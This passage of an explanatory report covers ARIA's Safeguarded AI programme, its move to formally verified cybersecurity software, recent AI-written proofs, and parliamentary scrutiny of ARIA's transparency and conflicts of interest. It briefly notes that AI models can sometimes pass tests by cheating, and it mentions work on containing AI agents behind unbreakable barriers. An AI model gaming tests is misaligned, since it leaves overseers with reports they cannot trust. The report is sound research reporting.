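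ARIA also wants the toolkit to cover physical systems, for which a complete proof may be too hard to find directly. One alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Here is a simple example with invented numbers. A controller removes a fifth of the error in a grid's frequency every second, while disturbances can add up to 0.02 hertz. If the error starts at no more than 0.1 hertz, then one second later it is at most:

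0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1 hertz

The same calculation applies to every later second, so the error never exceeds 0.1 hertz. The certificate is the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and checking it takes one line. When the controller is a neural network, finding a certificate by hand may be hopeless, but researchers can train a second network to look for one.

All this depends on the common mathematical language that the theory teams set out to define. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven of the theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, which may only mean that they have finished.

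Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the open-source toolkit to train their models. Proofs are much harder to fake than test results, which a model can sometimes get by cheating, because a proof has to hold in every case. Relying on AI companies is a large change from the original plan for a secretive non-profit. ARIA had made the £18 million conditional on governance that would keep the non-profit working for humanity at large, but now AI companies will develop much of the same ability under their own rules.

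### Cybersecurity and the HACMS precedent

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He chose software partly because researchers can get results faster with it than with physical systems, and he thought AI would change society too soon for slower work.

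AI was also making attacks easier. In its cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026, ARIA reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. A later Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann argued in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that finding and fixing such flaws one at a time would not be enough. AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

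ARIA's main precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and that Fisher had led. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it. One verified component was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Proving its 9,300 lines of code correct took about 27 person-years, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day. HACMS showed that verified software could withstand serious attack, but it did not show that verifying most of the software in use was practical.

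Dalrymple proposed the firewall while Gur was still in charge, but ARIA had already named Fisher as the next chief executive. The turn to cybersecurity suits her background, and she may have influenced the idea, though nothing published shows that she did.

The call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify software, and one independent "red team", which would attack it. They work in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds for six weeks, the red team attacks for a week, and everyone uses the last week to study the results and choose a harder target. About eight cycles fit between the planned start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA expected each blue team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, around half of a typical grant.

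ARIA backed eight projects with £22 million. One line of work is containing AI agents behind a barrier that they cannot get through, whatever they do. Researchers can try to prove that the barrier holds without predicting the agent's behaviour, so the problem is much easier than proving that the agent itself is safe. Another line of work is protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices, where one proof could benefit many people. Innovate UK Business Connect listed a further deadline of 31 October 2026 for teams seeking £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

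It isn't clear how all this fits into the budget. The original plans for tools, theory and sociotechnical work totalled about £23 million. Adding the £18 million from machine learning, £5.4 million for the first applications and £22 million for cybersecurity gives about £68 million, but ARIA still puts the programme at £59 million. Either some of the £18 million went to cybersecurity after all, or ARIA spent less than it had planned elsewhere.

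Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that rely purely on flaws in code. The rest involves methods that proofs about software do not prevent, such as phishing, in which the attacker deceives a person.

### Did the proofs arrive by default?

Dalrymple's forecast looked plausible when he made it, but much progress was still needed. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, ordinary AI models could write verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, but only 27 per cent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Early in 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

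Two much larger results followed that autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), dated 22 October, describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs are about the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so they also cover errors that a compiler might introduce. They run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

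On 10 November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which the Lean checker accepted. One property is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

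Anthropic's proofs show only that the libraries do not crash or misuse memory on inputs of up to 64 megabytes, not that they work correctly. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) pointed out that Google DeepMind verified a small program for one-to-one messaging built from Signal's code, not the whole library.

Still, AI companies did this within a year of the cancellation, so Dalrymple's forecast was right for software. An £18 million team would have struggled to keep up with them. The forecast remains untested for the rest of the work. TA2 (machine learning) was also supposed to produce AI that builds world models and trains controllers to satisfy them. Verifying messaging software is little evidence that this will arrive by default too.

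### Choosing what to prove

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether the statement matters. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that judging whether a statement matters is now the harder part of verification. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells expert help with that task, but they support their argument with evidence from several studies.

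Their clearest example begins with the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Researchers asked an AI model to translate the claim into Lean, and the model added a condition that *x* must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would correctly accept the proof, because the error is in the translation.

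Similar mistakes occur with real software. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a database system kept its copies in agreement, it largely reproduced the textbook method from a well-known paper. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with the actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for matching the software. In another study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the originals.

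The two large results of autumn 2026 dealt with this problem in different ways. Anthropic converted existing tests into specifications, which works well for a simple requirement such as "never crash". Google DeepMind had people guide the agent that wrote its specifications. Its 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, so a computer can check about 250 lines for every line that people have to trust. This saves a lot of labour, but a mistake in the 26,000 lines could still make the result worthless. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has made verification mainstream, but has little confidence in the label "formally verified" because systems that carry it can still have bugs.

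ARIA recognises the problem, and part of the toolkit is meant to help people question a specification by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. The red team can also find attacks that a specification left out.

### What became of the larger aim

AI safety researchers seem to have published little about the redirection. The best evidence that the programme gave up its larger aim comes from ARIA's own documents. In 2024, ARIA wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Its first priority is now software, which it had left out of its 2024 call for applications as too easy a target. A verified firewall can keep intruders out of a power station, but it does not limit what an AI system does once the owner has given it control of the station.

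There is a good case for the change, because secure software is useful even if companies and governments refuse to use a gatekeeper. The new thesis keeps much of the original design, including limits on the probability of harm, monitors and backup controllers. ARIA intends to return to physical systems as its tools improve and may open another call for applications in 2027. However, the programme is due to finish at the end of that year, which leaves very little time to build and test a controller for something like a power grid.

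Dalrymple's forecast also weakens the case for the cybersecurity projects. ARIA says its programmes should pursue work that is unlikely to happen without it, and it cancelled the machine-learning award because companies would probably do much of the work anyway. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then published their results on verified software within ten weeks of when ARIA's own teams were due to start. ARIA can still pay for work that AI companies have less reason to do, such as independent attacks on verified software, models of physical systems and better ways for people to agree on specifications. The work on specifications looks especially worth funding, because making proofs easier to produce helps little if people have specified the wrong thing.

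## What Parliament and critics asked about ARIA's accountability

ARIA could cancel an £18 million competition after one short conversation because Parliament had deliberately freed it from most outside approval. Parliament also left ARIA out of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for the information it holds. MPs, peers and journalists have asked ever since how outsiders can check how the agency spends public money.

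### The freedom of information exemption

Ministers announced ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act along with the agency in early 2021. They said ARIA would be a small body with little administrative capacity, and that answering requests would be a burden. The charity mySociety, which runs a website for making such requests, did not believe this was the real reason. Its *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* argued that a well-funded agency could give the job to one person. It also quoted Lord Callanan, who defended the policy in the Lords and called the Act a "truly malign piece of legislation".

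Maurice Frankel, director of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, objected to ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act in a statement published by Statewatch. He argued that parish councils have to answer information requests, as does DARPA under American law. He also said the British Act already protects commercial and research interests, so ARIA could have kept sensitive material private without an exemption.

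The news site openDemocracy asked to see the evidence that the government said had informed its decision to exempt ARIA from freedom of information law, but the business department refused. On 29 April 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2022) ruled against the department. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), a summary by barristers, the Commissioner accepted that ministers need a private space to develop policy, but decided that ARIA's £800 million budget and the unusual nature of the exemption gave the public a stronger interest in seeing the evidence. The Commissioner also thought disclosure was unlikely to deter ministers from frank discussion, since they were expected to be "robust".

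The department then released its reasons. Experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* said the reasons confirmed "how weak the government's case is". In November 2022, however, the Information Commissioner's Office let the department withhold ministers' emails and instant messages about the exemption (*Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy*, 2022).

Labour opposed the exemption before it took office but has kept it in government. On 8 July 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, reminded the science minister, Lord Vallance, that Labour's front bench had backed an amendment to remove it. Vallance, a former member of ARIA's board, replied that the government had "no plans" to remove it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The exemption does not seem to have changed since.

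Vallance said ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months on requests under a separate law about environmental information. That is about eight weeks' work for one person, and general requests would add to it, but one or two extra staff could handle the load. Lord Watts, a Labour peer, worried that someone could use AI to generate 100,000 questions in half an hour. But this would be a problem for every public body, and the Act already lets them refuse requests that are vexatious or too expensive to answer.

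### The request about "Scoping Our Planet"

Ministers had not exempted ARIA from the law on environmental information, which applies alongside the Freedom of Information Act. Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin, journalists at the newsletter Democracy for Sale, noticed this. According to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*, they asked on 5 August 2024 who had received grants under "Scoping Our Planet", a set of projects of up to £500,000 each to improve measurements of the Earth's climate.

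ARIA gave the journalists some of the information they had asked for but said that none of it was environmental. They complained, and the Information Commissioner took their side. ARIA then released nearly all of the rest. In March 2025 the Commissioner's decision, *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2025), upheld part of the complaint but let ARIA withhold a small portion of the information. The documents showed about £5 million going to startups and universities. Democracy for Sale reported nothing improper in them, which makes ARIA's resistance harder to understand.

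Gur was chief executive throughout. In November 2024, three months after the request, he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that ARIA would continue to be very open about "who we are funding". He called his policy "building in public" and said it attracted researchers ARIA would not otherwise have reached. When Baroness Neuberger asked why freedom of information law did not apply to ARIA, Gur said that might be a question for the parliamentarians who had made the decision.

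Clifford defended the arrangement to MPs in September 2025, saying that an ARIA subject to the Act but publishing much less would be worse than the present one. He may be right, but ARIA could answer requests and still publish as much as it does now. Voluntary publication also differs from a right to ask because ARIA decides what people see. In the "Scoping Our Planet" case, outsiders wanted something ARIA had not chosen to publish and needed the Commissioner's help to get it.

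### Climate cooling and the power to stop

The Exploring Climate Cooling programme was the hardest public test of Gur's approach. It funds research on geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate, for instance by making clouds reflect more sunlight. Democracy for Sale, citing the Guardian, put the programme at £50 million and noted that many scientists fear such research will distract from cutting emissions.

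In November 2024, Lord Berkeley asked what ARIA would do about a public backlash, and whether it might have to close a project if the reaction "got really bad". Clifford agreed that ARIA needed a plan. When the backlash came in 2025, Gur told MPs that citizens had real concerns which ARIA could not dismiss, but that many of those who wrote in did not seem to have read about its work. Some feared that ARIA would release toxic chemicals, but he said nothing in the programme did so. Clifford described the episode as "quite unpleasant" for staff and thanked the secretary of state for defending ARIA's independence.

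ARIA responded by publishing answers to common questions, and then the project proposals and contracts. One person still complained to the Information Commissioner that ARIA was withholding information. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office rejected the complaint in *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), finding that ARIA probably had nothing more to provide when it received the request. ARIA had first replied to the request with a link to its website. It supplied the proposals only when it reviewed that reply, possibly before it had published them.

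The programme also had stricter controls than most. Its director, Mark Symes, changed the plan after early comments, told applicants which kinds of work were excluded, and set up an oversight committee of international experts. The committee's members read every proposal that ARIA meant to fund and advised Gur, who made the final decision. They can ask for any information about the projects and raise concerns publicly at any time without ARIA's permission.

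Allison Gardner asked Gur whether the committee had the power to stop a project. "They don't. That is very important," he replied. He argued that a committee with that power would become cautious and settle on whatever all its members could accept, and ARIA would lose the variety of ideas it exists to fund. ARIA's board has an ethics subcommittee, but Gur did not want it to make decisions either. The power to stop a project therefore stays with the Programme Director and the chief executive, who chose the project.

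Gardner was worried about unintended consequences and about research that could also serve harmful purposes. She said people who work on AI ethics favour a "go, no-go" point, at which someone decides whether work may proceed. She called Gur's reasons understandable and moved on.

Gur's objection depends a good deal on the committee's voting rule. If each of five experts has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a project, and one objection is enough to block it, the committee will block 41 per cent of projects. If three members have to object, it will block fewer than 1 per cent. Real experts influence one another, and they may be too cautious because people will blame them for an accident but not for a discovery that never happened. Even so, ARIA could let a majority pause a project while the chief executive reconsiders it, and lose very little variety.

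The committee's right to speak out is still useful, because a public warning from ARIA's own experts would be very awkward for the agency. The right works best when harm develops slowly enough for public pressure to have an effect, and it depends on the members knowing what to ask for.

Gardner said in her question that ARIA had eventually had to bring the geoengineering work down. According to a footnote that the witnesses asked the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to add to the transcript, this was wrong, as ARIA had not closed any of the projects and the programme was still active.

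Gur admitted to MPs that he had pushed ARIA to be "a little bit too distant" from policy and regulation. He had wanted the agency to leave policy to politicians because nobody at ARIA is elected. In its brain technology programme, ARIA hardly dealt with regulators at first, but came to treat them as very important when it realised that its knowledge of the research could help them prepare. The programme seems to have passed ARIA's internal review, which is supposed to cover regulation, despite having had hardly any contact with regulators.

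### Money and where it goes

Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked how ARIA receives its money. In his experience, a public body requests cash from its department in instalments, and officials use those requests to question its plans. Clifford said ARIA also draws its money as it needs it, but the government approved a single business case at the start and does not approve each payment. ARIA explains what the money is for in what Gur called a "finance-to-finance conversation" that does not cover individual programmes. Neither witness knew of the department ever asking ARIA for savings.

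This protects programmes from officials who dislike risk. It also relies heavily on the original business case, but ARIA's funding plan had already departed from it. According to Gur, the Treasury examined ARIA's budget closely in the 2025 spending review, so the main financial check comes once every few years.

MPs also asked how ARIA's funding was divided between regions. Steve Race, the Labour MP for Exeter, said that over half went to London and the south-east and 4.7 per cent to the south-west. Gardner, who represents a West Midlands seat, said her region received 0.8 per cent. The West Midlands has about 9 per cent of the UK's population, so it received less than a tenth of what an equal split by population would have given it.

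Gur replied that ARIA's way of choosing proposals can favour people outside famous institutions. In one round of seed awards for plant research, none of the winners was in the south-east. He thought south-eastern institutions had been quicker to apply at first. Two directors were about to tour eight or nine regions to meet researchers. He had no explanation for the West Midlands and said ARIA should look into it. Later in the hearing he praised a Safeguarded AI project at the University of Birmingham, apparently without noticing that it was in Gardner's region. A year later Kathleen Fisher told peers that "we are not where we want to be" on regional funding.

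In 2024 Lord Drayson, the former science minister who doubted that ARIA's companies would stay in Britain, asked who would own the results of a project ARIA was funding at Cornell University in the United States. Gur said Cornell would, because the institutions ARIA funds keep their intellectual property wherever they are based. If they license it to an organisation outside the UK, an extra royalty comes back to Britain. ARIA takes no shares in the companies it helps.

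Clifford argued that adoption matters more than ownership because innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and most of the rest goes to consumers. But British consumers also benefit from inventions that other countries pay for, so the figure is a better argument for some country to fund research than for Britain to fund it. As Gur described it, the royalty applies when someone licenses an invention abroad, but he did not say what happens if a foreign company buys the British firm that owns the invention.

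Drayson returned to this on 8 September 2026, when Fisher appeared before the same committee. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), he asked why most of ARIA's Activation Partners were American. He feared they would become "acquisition partners" who passed the best British inventions to foreign investors. Fisher said that ARIA required the partners to set up in the UK and invest all the money there, and that a company's survival mattered more than where its investors came from. Keeping companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", she said. Her answer is reasonable, since ARIA cannot fix the British investment market, but it does not address Drayson's concern about later sales.

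ARIA's short funding terms add to the risk. When a programme ends, its best projects need another funder. If no British funder takes them on, foreign investors are the obvious alternative.

### Conflicts of interest

Malthouse also asked what would stop a Programme Director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur said ARIA had thorough rules for incoming staff, which barred them from funding anything they might have a financial interest in. The rules for those leaving were still "in development", so nothing specific would have prevented Malthouse's hypothetical example, in which a director announced they were joining an organisation they had given £10 million.

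Gur planned to take a policy to the next board meeting, about four weeks later, but did not know whether the board would approve it. ARIA does not seem to have said publicly whether the board did. Under the rule Gur outlined, directors would have to tell ARIA as soon as they began talking to a possible employer, and then withdraw from decisions about that employer. The rule would not cover a director who favoured an organisation first and began talks with it later. A waiting period before taking such a job would address this better, but might put off the entrepreneurs ARIA wants to hire.

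Gur was in no great hurry because he expected no director to leave for at least 18 months. David Dalrymple gave up his post within about eight months but stayed on as an adviser, so the gap in the rules may not have mattered in his case.

The conflict of interest that caused the most trouble involved ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, and arose after Gur had left. In 2024 Lord Borwick asked Clifford whether advising the government on AI compromised his independence, and Clifford said it helped ARIA by strengthening his relationships in the department. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford was joining the company. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, described his job there as managing relations with governments outside North America. Clifford intended to remain ARIA's chair.

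Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Clifford's Anthropic role within two days. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), he said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian, however, said that senior MPs had forced him out.

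The government had known since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister's reply to Onwurah, says officials assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and neither he nor ARIA was to let the company profit from what he learned as chair. He was then to remain as chair until 6 November under tighter conditions, which required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight and make no partnerships with Anthropic.

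ARIA's board does not choose programmes, so Clifford could not have steered a grant to Anthropic directly. But he could see what ARIA was planning, and he helped to set its overall direction. The ban on partnerships was also a disadvantage for ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI team wants AI companies to use its tools. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by leaving the room, and McDonald gave no example. Fisher told peers that ARIA had played no part in the decision and that its chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency.

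### What ARIA has to do and what it chooses to do

Many of the assurances that Gur gave Parliament described good practice that ARIA could later abandon.

| Practice | What it rests on | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly accounts and an outside audit | The Act that created ARIA | Parliament |
| Answering environmental requests | Environmental Information Regulations | The government or Parliament |
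| Managing the chair's conflicts | A code for the boards of public bodies | The government |
| Royalty on licences abroad | ARIA's contracts | ARIA, for new grants |
| Publishing programme plans, proposals and contracts | Mainly ARIA's own policy | ARIA |
| The climate committee's right to speak out | ARIA's own arrangements | ARIA |

The accounts give the public some useful information, including that ARIA paid Gur about £450,000 in the year to March 2024. The National Audit Office audits them every year to check whether the figures are right and whether ARIA spent the money for the purposes Parliament intended. In these audits, the auditors do not judge whether ARIA backed the right research. They can carry out a separate study of value for money, but they do not appear to have published one on ARIA.

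Every quarter, ARIA also publishes a list of its contracts and grants worth more than £25,000, and it tells the public a lot for a research funder. A minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) that the government leaves ARIA free to choose its projects and procedures. So the public's right to know more depends mostly on the subject. Anyone can demand information about the climate cooling grants, and the Commissioner can make ARIA reply, but the public has no such right to know why ARIA chose its eight cybersecurity projects.
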